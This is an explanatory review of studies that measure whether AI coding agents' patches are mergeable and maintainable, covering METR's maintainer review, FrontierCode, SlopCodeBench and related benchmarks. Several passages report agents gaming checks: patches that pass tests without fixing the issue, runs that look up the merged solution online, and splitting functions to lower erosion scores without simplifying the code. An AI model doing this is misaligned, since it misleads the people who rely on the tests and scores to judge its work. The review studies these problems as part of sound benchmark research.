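METR did not tell the maintainers whether a patch came from a person or an AI, because some maintainers object to AI-written code regardless of its quality. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) collected the reasons maintainers gave for closing pull requests they regarded as AI slop. These ranged from concrete faults, such as a failed build, to "looks AI to me". The maintainers in METR's study could probably still identify the source of some patches, since AI-written code has recognisable patterns and a maintainer might remember a human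 fix that the project had merged years earlier.

Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one a maintainer would reject. To check this assumption, it had maintainers review a small extra sample of 31 failing patches covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of those issues. OpenAI's audit found unfair tests far more often, but neither sample was random.

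### The human baseline

Maintainers disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier decisions. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the human patches that the projects had originally merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

Most of the rejected human patches seem to have been close to mergeable. Maintainers also rated each patch's progress towards being mergeable, and the human patches averaged about 90%. About 85% of them scored at least 80%.

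METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's attempts, the adjusted score is

34% ÷ 68% = 50%

The test scores need no such adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

The division treats every human patch as truly mergeable and every rejection of one as a mistake. It also assumes that maintainers make this mistake equally often with agents' patches, and that they never accept a bad patch. The last assumption favours the agents. Suppose maintainers accept 68% of good patches but also 10% of bad ones. If q is the share of a model's attempts that are good, an acceptance rate of 34% means that

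0.68q + 0.10(1 − q) = 0.34

and q is about 41% rather than 50%. The baseline is also imprecise, because it rests on only 47 patches. The margin of error is roughly 13 points either way, which would put the adjusted score in the example anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's published error margins leave this uncertainty out.

### How many patches the maintainers rejected

On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points higher than their raw acceptance rates and 24.2 points higher than their adjusted rates. The adjusted gap has a standard error of 2.7 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance in which of the agents' patches were sampled.

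The two gaps together imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, which the adjustment raises to about a third. Maintainers therefore rejected about 60% of the patches that passed, or a little over 40% after the adjustment. METR's summary gives this share as "roughly half".

METR also applied a looser standard that counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The agents' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores, so the gap can't be explained by maintainers rejecting nearly finished patches over minor details.

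The gap looks even larger when converted into task length. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes when it meant that maintainers would merge the patch. For GPT-5 the figures were 39 minutes and 2 minutes. Most SWE-bench tasks are short and of similar length, so these estimates rely heavily on extrapolation, and the sizes of the differences are less reliable than their direction.

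The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so the pytest figure could reflect either the project's standards or that reviewer's own strictness. Maintainers saw several attempts at the same issue, which could have made them stricter or more lenient over time, but METR found no sign of either.

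### Why they rejected them

The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons. Some patches didn't fix the issue or had bugs, some fixed it but broke other code, and some worked but were too verbose or didn't follow the project's standards. The first two are functional faults that the tests had missed.

The mix changed from model to model:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the issue.
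- Claude Opus 4 had hardly any more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It failed the tests less often, though, and more of its patches had code quality as their only problem.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.
- GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

METR recorded one main reason for each rejection, so a patch with both a bug and poor style would count only under the bug. Style problems were probably more common than the breakdown suggests. METR also didn't study later work on the projects, so it didn't check whether code that maintainers rejected as hard to maintain would have made that work harder.

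### How fair the comparison is

The human patches in SWE-bench had an advantage because they were final versions, including any changes the original reviewers had asked for, while the agents got one attempt and no feedback. The first version of the Pydantic patch would probably have counted as a rejection in METR's study, although its author needed only one comment to fix it. METR acknowledges this advantage and doesn't conclude that agents are unable to write mergeable code. It expects better prompting to solve many of the remaining problems.

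A company deciding whether to use an agent should care about the total time to a finished patch, including review and corrections, and METR didn't measure that time. But the usual training reward scores the patch as first submitted, as METR's maintainers did, so a single attempt is the right basis for judging that reward.

The maintainers also lacked their usual automated checks, which METR couldn't run on such old versions of the projects. METR told them that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. A maintainer who can't run the code may reject a patch out of caution or approve one with a bug that the checks would have exposed.

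Two other choices made the review more lenient. METR removed leftover debugging files from the agents' patches and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests. In the August study, all four patches that passed had inadequate tests, so requiring adequate tests could have lowered the acceptance rate considerably.

The patches were also small. The human versions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the August study. A larger change gives a reviewer more to object to, so the gap may be wider on bigger tasks. The August result of none out of 15 is consistent with this, but it isn't conclusive because it came from different reviewers and a single older model.

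Real merge decisions also show a gap between agents and people. In *Merged, Not Measured*, maintainers merged 41% of the agents' performance fixes and 80% of the people's. However, the agents and the people worked on different problems, and authorship was not hidden from the maintainers.

### Whether merge rates are improving

METR also asked whether acceptance by maintainers was rising as fast as test scores. It fitted one straight line to the five models' test scores by release date and another to their adjusted acceptance rates. The acceptance line rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly. If that were right, test scores would overstate progress more with each new model.

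The evidence for this is weak. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the 95% range runs from about −1 to 20 and includes zero. Much of the effect also comes from one model, GPT-5, which came out near the end of the period and did badly on code quality, so it lowered the end of the acceptance trend line. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, which meant dropping GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. The result also differs between projects. At scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores, though that estimate is very uncertain too.

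The Entropic Thoughts post *Are LLMs not getting better?* argues that the same data show no rise in acceptance rates since early 2025. It compares three descriptions of the data: METR's rising line, a single step up in late 2024, and a flat line. The author fits each description to all the models but one, predicts the missing score, and repeats this for every model. The flat line had the lowest average squared error, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the rising line. The author concludes that language models had not become better at programming for over a year.

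The numbers don't support such a strong conclusion. Their square roots give typical errors of about 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 percentage points, so the flat line wins by less than 1.5 points, on five models. The flat line also beat the step, so the test would also imply that nothing improved in late 2024, though the author thinks something may have. METR's figures show a large improvement between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a test that can't detect that jump is unlikely to detect a smaller one. Only one of the five models came out before the supposed step, so when that model is left out, no data remain for estimating the earlier level.

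The observation is partly true, because progress on the tests also slowed during 2025. The number of passing patches was 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60 for Claude Opus 4, 61 for GPT-5 and 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By either measure, most of the gain came between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

But patches can improve while the acceptance rate stays flat, because maintainers accept a patch only if everything about it is good enough. With Claude Opus 4, many outright failures became working patches with poor style, and the acceptance rate barely moved.

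On the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that the sample in *Are LLMs not getting better?* mixes companies' flagship models with cheaper ones, which would blur any trend. The commenter also complained that the data stop before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many programmers regarded as a clear advance. Another commenter suggested that pull requests written by people might be accepted on first review no more than 50% of the time. In a postscript to the post, the author acknowledges claims of a recent improvement, but replies that people had said the same throughout 2025 and that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for later models.

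### Models released since

None of the later studies listed in METR's *Notes* up to mid-November 2026 repeats the review with newer models, and no other group appears to have done so with the patches' sources concealed and a human baseline. The benchmark by Lu and colleagues covers newer models, but it grades patches by rules that maintainers wrote in advance.

Programmers' impressions mostly suggest improvement. Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI tools, felt in January that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in late 2025, could handle much harder coding problems than earlier models. The newest model METR tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out just before them. de Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a terminal library, and writes that AI fixes went from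 wrong or lazy to roughly right over the past year. Lamb's complaints about DataFusion date from December 2026, but they partly concern people who submit a dozen patches in an afternoon without reading them, which better models would not prevent.

The evidence on scope and tests is firmer. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 6,728 test-passing patches that 18 recent models had written for SWE-bench Verified. The typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer, but 61% of the extra edits were to tests and another 13% to documentation, both of which METR's staff had found missing in August 2025. To check the quality of the tests, the researchers planted small bugs in a sample of the patched programs. The agents' tests caught 68% of the bugs, compared with 77% for the benchmark's own tests.

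The researchers also removed each block of changes individually and reran the benchmark's tests. On average, the tests still passed for 11% of an agent's blocks and about 14% of a developer's. Developers had the smaller share of unneeded blocks when the researchers also counted a block as needed if it changed the program's behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch, although that standard naturally favours developers. Neither result shows the kind of bloat that the line counts suggest. On a second benchmark with larger tasks, most of the extra edits were code, but agents and developers again had similar shares of unneeded blocks.

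Violations of project conventions seem harder to prevent. Li tested four models against conditions drawn from real reviews. GPT-5.5 did best, but 29.5% of its working repairs broke the condition even when the instructions stated it plainly, and 45.4% did when the instructions left it out. This partly tests METR's view that better prompting would solve many of the problems, and suggests that stating a requirement removes about a third of the violations. The other three models, however, fixed the underlying bug less often when the instructions included the condition, by 3 to 10 percentage points, though Li ran each task only once per setting.

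These rates don't measure how often maintainers would reject patches. Li built the tasks so that a natural repair could break the condition, which makes violations more likely than in everyday work. Li also dropped review comments about naming, formatting and documentation because they are hard to test automatically, so the benchmark misses many reasons a maintainer might send a patch back.

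## Mergeability written down as grading rules

METR's maintainers read all 296 patches themselves, and judging a new model's patches the same way would mean hiring them again. For FrontierCode, a benchmark launched in June 2026, Cognition asked maintainers to write their standards down once, as rules that a program could apply to any number of patches. Lu and colleagues mention METR's findings among their reasons for building the benchmark.

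More than 20 open-source developers wrote the original 150 tasks from 36 repositories they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The agent gets a short description of the change and the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. It has to work out the rest from the code, as a new contributor would.

### Blockers and points

Each task has a rubric, a list of criteria for grading the patch. Some criteria are blockers, meaning the maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed one. Blockers include correct behaviour, but a maintainer can also make speed or the size of the change a blocker. Non-blockers cover qualities such as readability, which a maintainer would like but might not insist on.

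A patch that fails any blocker scores 0. A patch that clears them all gets a weighted share of the points:

score = weight of the criteria it meets ÷ total weight

Suppose an agent makes five attempts at a task. Three clear every blocker and earn 80% of the points each, and the other two each fail one blocker and score zero. The average score is 48%, but 60% of the attempts are mergeable by the rubric's standard, which Cognition calls the pass rate. The pass rate can't be lower than the average score, because a passing patch earns at most 100%. A FrontierCode score of 34% therefore means that at least 34% of the attempts cleared every blocker.

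With a score of zero, an agent can't offset a broken feature with tidy code. But a patch that needs one more line also gets the same score as a patch that does nothing, whereas a maintainer would ask for the line and then merge.

### Checks beyond ordinary tests

FrontierCode still uses hidden tests to check behaviour, and commands to check whether the project builds and meets its formatting rules. Lu and colleagues added several other kinds of check.

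One rule grades the agent's own tests by running them on the old code, where they have to fail, like SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests. This check would have caught many of the merged performance fixes in *Merged, Not Measured*, whose tests also passed on the slow code. But when the task adds a new function, any test that calls it will fail on the old code because the function doesn't exist yet, even if the test checks nothing useful.

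Another check limits the scope of the patch. The maintainer can list files the agent is allowed or forbidden to change, cap the number of changed lines, or have a language model check that the edits stay inside a particular function.

A third deals with tests that reject good patches because of a name, like the Pylint task that required a function called `get_annotation`. Cognition built mutagent, a tool that uses a language model to adjust the tests (or the application code) to fit the names and error messages the agent chose. The adjusted tests then run as usual. This allows for different designs, but the language model's adjustments must not hide a real fault.

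For style and design, a language model scores the patch against a written instruction from the maintainer, and the patch meets the criterion if the score reaches a threshold. This is the most subjective part of the grading. Lu and colleagues don't name the model, which would be useful to know because a language model might give higher scores to code that resembles its own.

Each task's author tries to break the rubric before Cognition accepts it. They write a patch they know is wrong and try to get it through, then write a correct patch that differs from the reference solution and see whether the rubric rejects it. Cognition's agent Devin looks for more loopholes. The author also writes four solutions of deliberately different quality, to check that the scores spread out between 0 and 100%. A Cognition researcher reviews every task at the end.

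### The LOG_WARNING task

One task comes from jsonschema, a C++ program. Its code printed warnings in many places, and the maintainer wanted them all to go through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. The function adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the message to standard error, the channel that programs use to report problems. C++ code can also write to that channel directly, using `std::cerr`.

Some of the warnings run over several lines. With the messages changed and shortened, the two ways of handling them are:

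```cpp
// What the rubric requires: one call for the whole message
LOG_WARNING() << "This deletes the identifiers.\n"
              << "Other files may depend on them.\n";

// Claude Opus 4.8: only the first line uses the function
LOG_WARNING() << "This deletes the identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other files may depend on them.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so no test of the output can distinguish them. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the second, possibly to avoid a different mistake. Calling `LOG_WARNING()` separately for each line would have printed "warning:" on every one.

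The second version would cause trouble if the maintainers later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to send warnings to a log file. The whole message would move to the file in the first version, but in the second only the first line would move, and the rest would still appear on the user's screen, where it would no longer make sense. Someone would then have to find every warning that the agent split this way.

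The maintainer made this a blocker, so Opus 4.8's patch scores 0 on the task. This score is harsh for something a contributor could fix in a few minutes after one comment. It is still defensible without the worry about later changes, because the description asked for all warning logs to go through the function, and the second line is part of a warning.

The rule is based on a prediction that it will prevent problems later, and FrontierCode doesn't follow the project to find out whether anyone ever changes where `LOG_WARNING()` writes. The benchmark measures whether code looks maintainable to people with long experience of the project, though Lu and colleagues call it the strongest available signal of whether a model writes maintainable code.

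### Scores on the first two versions

Cognition grades each model five times at every effort level and publishes the average for the best-scoring level. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led on all three task sets, scoring 13.4% on Diamond (the 50 hardest tasks), 34.3% on Main (the 100 hardest), and 51.8% on Extended (all 150). GPT-5.5 came second on Diamond with 6.3%.

Opus 4.8's 13.4% average on the hardest 50 tasks gives a gloomier picture than the rest of its results. Those tasks are also part of Main, the hardest 100, where it averaged 34.3%, so it must have averaged about 55% on the other 50 in Main. The same arithmetic gives about 87% for the 50 easiest tasks, so the model was close to the maximum on a third of the benchmark, even by maintainers' rules. These estimates are approximate because the best effort level could differ from one set to another.

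Version 1.1 followed within a month. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it separates legitimate use of the internet from looking up a solution, and gives a run zero if the agent looked one up. Reading a library's documentation is part of ordinary programming, but because the tasks come from public projects, an agent that can browse the web may also find the code that the maintainers eventually merged.

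On this version, Pan and colleagues give Opus 4.8 a Main score of 46.5%, while the same model scored 34.3% a month earlier. A rule that turns some scores into zeros can't have raised the average, so something else must also have changed, perhaps the tasks, the agents' internet access, or the software that ran the agents. The extra 12 points aren't progress by the model, and scores from different versions don't belong on the same trend line.

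Scores within version 1.1 are comparable, and they rose from the 46.5% that was the highest in Pan and colleagues' July comparison to 53.3% for GPT-6 Astra by September and 54.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 by late October. Small differences mean little on 100 tasks. If the tasks are treated as a sample of similar ones, the standard error of a Main score could be as large as 5 points, although comparisons between models on the same tasks are more precise. Cognition advertises that its SWE-2 came within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 (50.0% against 50.9%), and it is fair to read the two as about level.

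The scores also depend on the program that runs each model, so a difference between two models' scores may partly come from their programs. Epoch AI lists several of these programs, including Claude Code, Codex and Cognition's own Devin.

### Thoroughness in version 2.0

Version 2.0 came out on October 27, 2026. Cognition drew its tasks from 55% more repositories and added security fixes and performance work. Its reference solutions modify 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and its tasks have 43% more blockers.

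Many of the criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness. They require something that the description doesn't mention but that a careful programmer would infer from it and the code. In Cognition's first example, the user reports a bug in one part of the program, and a thorough agent also fixes the same bug in a similar part. In the calendar program from earlier, the user might report that adding a year to 29 February causes a crash. If the separate code for subtracting a year has the same mistake, a patch that repairs only the addition does what the user asked, but subtracting a year still causes a crash.

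Version 2.0 grades such faults, which most benchmarks don't score. This catches agents that do only the literal minimum, and Cognition's experience with Devin suggests that users often encounter such agents.

A thoroughness requirement also brings back a problem from SWE-bench, whose tests sometimes demanded things no one had asked for. Unlike those demands, the requirement is supposed to be something an agent can infer, but people will disagree about what is inferable, as they could over the numeric database passwords in *SWE-ABS*. Thoroughness can also conflict with limits on scope, because fixing the second bug means editing code the user never mentioned. The maintainer has to decide which matters more for each task, and the agent has to guess that decision.

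### Why some models fell further than others

Cognition published scores on both versions for eight models, each at its best effort level:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
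| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

Scores fell between the two columns because the evaluation got harder, not because any model got worse. The change affected some models more than others, and SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth.

The extra blockers don't explain why the scores fell unevenly. As a rough model, suppose an agent has the same chance of clearing each blocker, independently of the others, and treat its score as its pass rate. With 43% more blockers, a pass rate of p becomes p to the power 1.43. Opus 5.5 would then fall from 54.6% to about 42% and SWE-2 from 50.0% to about 37%, roughly 13 points each. Opus 5.5 actually did slightly better than this, and SWE-2 did far worse. The new tasks must have been harder for SWE-2 in some way besides having more blockers.

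SWE-2 led Kimi K3, the model that Cognition started from, by 5.8 points on version 1.1 of FrontierCode and by 6.2 on version 2.0. This counts against the suspicion that Cognition had fitted SWE-2 to version 1.1. If training had taught SWE-2 the peculiarities of the old tasks, its lead should have shrunk on the new ones. The suspicion arises because the benchmark and the model share a source. Pan and colleagues write that Cognition has been refining its principles of good software engineering both in FrontierCode and in the training of its models.

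Cognition wrote both versions, so a model that had learned the company's taste in code might keep its lead on each. But SWE-2 also beat Kimi K3 by a similar margin, 4.5 to 5.8 points, on all three of the other benchmarks that Cognition reported in September. Training therefore seems to have made SWE-2 a somewhat better programmer in general, starting from a model that was weak on the harder tasks.

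A sign of that weakness appeared before version 2.0 existed. On Terminal-Bench 4, another difficult benchmark, SWE-2 scored 27.3% in September and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%. Cognition, using one task as an example, describes that benchmark's tasks as fully specified, so SWE-2's low score can't have come mainly from failing to guess unstated wishes. Much of its fall on FrontierCode may also have had other causes.

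Version 2.0 separates these models better than version 1.1, with 28 points between the top and bottom scores instead of 11. But the lower scores can't show that Opus 5.5 is more thorough than SWE-2, or that its code will be easier to maintain, because Cognition changed the size of the tasks, the kinds of task and the rules together, and a total score doesn't show which change made the difference.

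### Private tasks and a maker with products to sell

Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private to keep them out of training data, a sensible precaution given that models could reproduce parts of the answers to SWE-bench Verified. But outsiders found most of the known flaws in SWE-bench by reading its tasks and running its tests. With FrontierCode, they can examine only the examples that Cognition chose to publish. Model developers can get their models scored, but that doesn't let the public check the rules behind the scores.

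The company also has an interest in the results. It sells Devin, trains the SWE models that run in it, and put SWE-2's FrontierCode score in the first paragraph of the model's launch post. It has ties to other companies on the leaderboard, too. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) presents Silas Alberti, who worked on both FrontierCode and SWE-1.7, as a customer who has tested nearly every Claude model inside Devin. Claude models came first in the launch results for both FrontierCode 1.0 and 2.0.

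Cognition's business is more likely to have influenced what the benchmark counts as good work than to have influenced the scores. A company that sells an autonomous agent has reason to care about short, informal requests and about agents that finish without asking questions. Maintainers who prefer contributors to ask before starting might write different rules. None of this is evidence that the scores are rigged, and Cognition did publish a new version in which its own model dropped to sixth.

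### Predicted merges

Lu and colleagues write that any patch meeting the maintainers' criteria "would actually be approved". The launch post doesn't test this prediction by showing finished patches to maintainers. A maintainer who writes rules in advance has to imagine what agents will do. An agent may find a design that the maintainer would have liked but the rules forbid, or write messy code that no rule covers.

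Lu and colleagues report an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro as their main accuracy figure. Elsewhere in the post, they describe the 81% as a reduction in all misclassifications compared with other leading benchmarks. In both cases, they define errors as accepting wrong solutions or rejecting correct ones, so a grader could make no errors and still disagree with maintainers about which correct patches to merge.

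The rules also seem stricter than real reviews, so some patches that real maintainers accepted would probably fail FrontierCode. In version 2.0, Cognition's reference solution differs from the code the project merged in 80% of tasks, up from 60% in version 1.0. Some of these differences exist because maintainers combined several pull requests into one task or wrote new requests of their own. But Cognition's audits also frequently found edge cases that the merged code had missed, and one found a security vulnerability.

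METR accounted for its reviewers' strictness by having them grade human patches too, of which they accepted 68%. Lu and colleagues give no such baseline, so it is hard to say how far Opus 4.8's 34.3% was from what a competent human contributor would have scored on a first submission. Maintainers could both supply the baseline and test the rules by reading a mixture of human and agent patches without seeing the scores and deciding which ones to merge.

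## Complexity and duplication as agents extend their own code

FrontierCode needs a maintainer to write rules for every task. Other researchers treat maintainability as something software can measure by counting features of the code, such as branches and copied lines. These counts are easy to compute, so researchers can repeat them after each change in a long series. But they only predict the trouble that later changes will bring.

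### Measuring complexity and redundancy

One long-established measure is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976. It counts the independent paths through a function. In simple code, that is the number of decision points plus one:

```python
def delivery_fee(total, express):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    if express:
        return 8
    return 4
```

An order can take three paths through this function (free, express or standard delivery). The function has two `if` statements, so its complexity is 3. Adding a rule for overseas orders would raise it to 4.

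Cyclomatic complexity doesn't measure how hard each decision in the code is to follow. A function that lists delivery fees for twelve countries, with one `if` for each, has a complexity of 13 but is easy to read.

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, use cyclomatic complexity to define structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in very complex functions. Each function first gets a mass:

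mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

The square root stops length from outweighing complexity. Then

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Take an invented program with three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_order` | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| `price_order` | 12 | 25 | 12 × 5 = 60 |
| `print_receipt` | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |

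Only `price_order` has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 60 ÷ 100 = 0.60. The cutoff makes the result sensitive to small edits. If an agent moved about half the branches of `price_order` into a helper function, the two functions would have complexities of 6 and 7. Erosion would fall to zero, although the program would still make the same decisions.

The benchmark's other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

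verbosity = lines that are flagged, duplicated or both ÷ all lines

Verbosity is the share of a program's lines that are duplicated or flagged by any of 137 patterns for wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once. If a 200-line program has 30 flagged lines and 50 duplicated lines, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is (30 + 50 − 10) ÷ 200 = 0.35.

### Tasks that grow in stages

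SlopCodeBench has 36 problems, each split into three to eight stages called checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total. At the first checkpoint, the agent gets an empty folder and a description of a program. At each later one, it gets new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the conversation in which it wrote that code. Hidden tests check only the program's external behavior, so the agent can choose the internal design. The standard prompt tells the agent to solve the specification completely and adds, "That is all you need to do."

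One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. Its five checkpoints are:

1. Search Python files for exact text or text patterns.
2. Add JavaScript and C++.
3. Match code by its structure instead of its text.
4. Add more selective rules and automatic fixes.
5. Add Go, Rust and Java.

An agent can scatter assumptions about Python throughout its first version and still pass every test at checkpoint 1. It then has to find those assumptions at checkpoint 2, and checkpoint 5 adds three more languages. If the agent had kept all language-specific code in one place, it could add each new language there.

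The first specification only hints that other languages are coming. Each search rule has an optional `languages` list, which at that stage may contain only "python", and a careful programmer might guess from the list that more will be added. By checkpoint 5, one agent's solution handled every kind of rule inside one loop in a single 117-line function.

### How the code changed

Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models, and no agent passed every test at every checkpoint of even one problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed 14.8% of checkpoints (29 of 196) under the strict standard, which requires passing all the new tests and all the tests from earlier checkpoints. Counting only the new tests, it passed 28.1%. It passed the tests for the main features at 66.8% of checkpoints, so it usually built what the specification described but missed edge cases. The strict rate is low partly because the tests are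 demanding and agents have to infer some of the edge cases.

Erosion rose between the start and end of 77% of runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average complexity of each program's most complex function increased from 27.5 to 69.0. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's `main()` function grew from 38 lines with a complexity of 13 at the first checkpoint to 240 lines with a complexity of 92 at the eighth. The agent had replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with its own loop, which repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options. A short helper function would have removed most of the repetition.

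Duplication also explains most of the rise in verbosity. It grew by 96% over the runs, while the density of flagged patterns rose by only 0.3%.

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard from one of the benchmark's funders, includes models from late 2026. GPT-6 Astra now has the best strict rate, 16.3%, and passed three more checkpoints than GPT 5.5. Erosion hasn't clearly improved. It was 0.49 for GPT 5.5, and the newer models range from 0.47 for Claude Fable 5.1 to 0.79 for GPT-6 Sol at medium effort. Erosion seems to depend on effort. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.70 at medium effort and 0.50 at a much higher setting, which cost about four times as much. Verbosity has fallen further, from 0.32 for GPT 5.5 to 0.16 for GPT-6 Astra at its higher setting.

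Small differences in scores on this leaderboard mean little. It doesn't show which prompt each run used. Its three GPT 5.4 entries match runs with three different prompts, and their erosion scores range from 0.28 to 0.51. The scoring has also changed. An older copy of Snorkel AI's page lists a verbosity score of 0.27 for the same GPT 5.5 run.

### Asking for cleaner code

If agents write tangled code because nobody asked for anything better, a prompt might fix it. Orlanski and colleagues tested one prompt that made the agent plan first and another, called anti-slop, that listed bad habits to avoid. These are the results for anti-slop, with each model's standard result first:

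| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Strict pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

The paper's abstract says initial erosion and verbosity fell by "up to a third", which fits verbosity but understates the effect on erosion. In the body of the paper, initial erosion falls by up to 62.3% and initial verbosity by up to 34.8%, and the averages in the table show erosion falling by between a third and nearly 60%.

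The code still got worse from there, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt produced code that improved from start to finish. Orlanski and colleagues conclude that prompts improve the starting point without slowing the decline. But the better start makes a large difference. With the standard prompt, agents' erosion rose by about 2.6 points per checkpoint. At that rate, erasing GPT 5.5's 28-point advantage would take more than ten checkpoints, and no problem in the benchmark has more than eight.

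GPT 5.5 passed fewer checkpoints with the anti-slop prompt (18 instead of 29), and the two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average. The anti-slop prompt also names several of the things the benchmark measures, including oversized functions, long chains of `if` and `else`, and variables used only once, so some of the improvement may come from agents working through that list. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (2026) reports that a prompt's effect depends on the architecture the agent is changing, so the effect may not carry over to other programs.

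*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) replaced one-off advice with repeated measurement. Each time an agent changed some code, a tool listed the changed functions with a complexity above 6 and asked the agent to simplify them. A control group received equally frequent reminders without measurements. On 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems, final erosion in the control group was 0.43 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 0.53 for GLM-5.3 Flash and 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna. With the complexity reports, erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. The measurements added little for Claude Haiku 5.5, because the reminder alone brought its erosion down to 0.05.

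So agents can keep erosion from rising if they get regular feedback about it. To test whether their code was really simpler, the researchers took both groups' code and merged every eligible helper function that was called from only one place back into its caller. For DeepSeek, GLM and Luna, only 8–18% of the difference in erosion between the groups remained. Most of the gain had come from splitting large functions, as in the `price_order` example. Some of the simplification was real, since total branching fell by 14–21% for these three models. Splitting a large function can also help readers if each piece does one clear job, but arbitrary splits would improve the erosion score just as much.

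Correctness showed no clear difference when agents also received reports on lines that their own tests had skipped. Their pass rate on the hidden tests was 1.7 percentage points lower on average (95% range −3.6 to +0.1), and some of the researchers' alternative analyses found a small loss.

### Long sequences in real projects

Agents in SlopCodeBench write programs from scratch, whereas most professional programmers work on existing software. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from the histories of 68 Python projects. In each task, agents develop a project from one point in its history to a later one, which took the human developers an average of 233 days and 71 commits (saved changes). An architect agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, then a programmer agent implements them. This cycle repeats up to 20 times.

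After each round, progress is the share of the gap between the starting version and the human version that the agents have closed:

progress = (tests passing now − tests passing at the start) ÷ (tests passing in the human version − tests passing at the start)

If the code passes fewer tests than at the start, progress is negative and is measured on a separate scale. The final score, EvoScore, averages progress over all rounds and can give later rounds more weight. Suppose one agent reaches 0.6 in each of two rounds, while another reaches 0.4 and then 0.8. With equal weights, both score 0.6. If the second round counts double, the first agent still scores 0.6, but the second scores 0.67.

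Chen and colleagues reason that the benefits of maintainable code appear later, so if a model ranks higher when later results count for more, they take that as a sign that it favours maintainability. By that standard, Kimi, GLM and Qwen models tend to favour it. But an agent that merely works slowly would also rise in the rankings, regardless of the quality of its code.

They also measured regressions, in which a change breaks a test that used to pass. Of the 20 models, only two Claude Opus models avoided regressions throughout more than half of their tasks, and most did so in fewer than a quarter. These rates probably overstate the problem, because the instructions forbid both agents from running tests. The programmer agent's mistakes are therefore discovered only after the round ends, whereas most programmers would run the tests before handing over their work.

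*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a more informative comparison. It divides the histories of seven projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of new functionality. Agents attempted the milestones both separately, starting from the project's own code, and in sequence, starting from their own earlier code. The score combines how much of the new behaviour works with how much of the old behaviour still works. Agents scored over 80% on separate milestones and at most 38% in sequence. On scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

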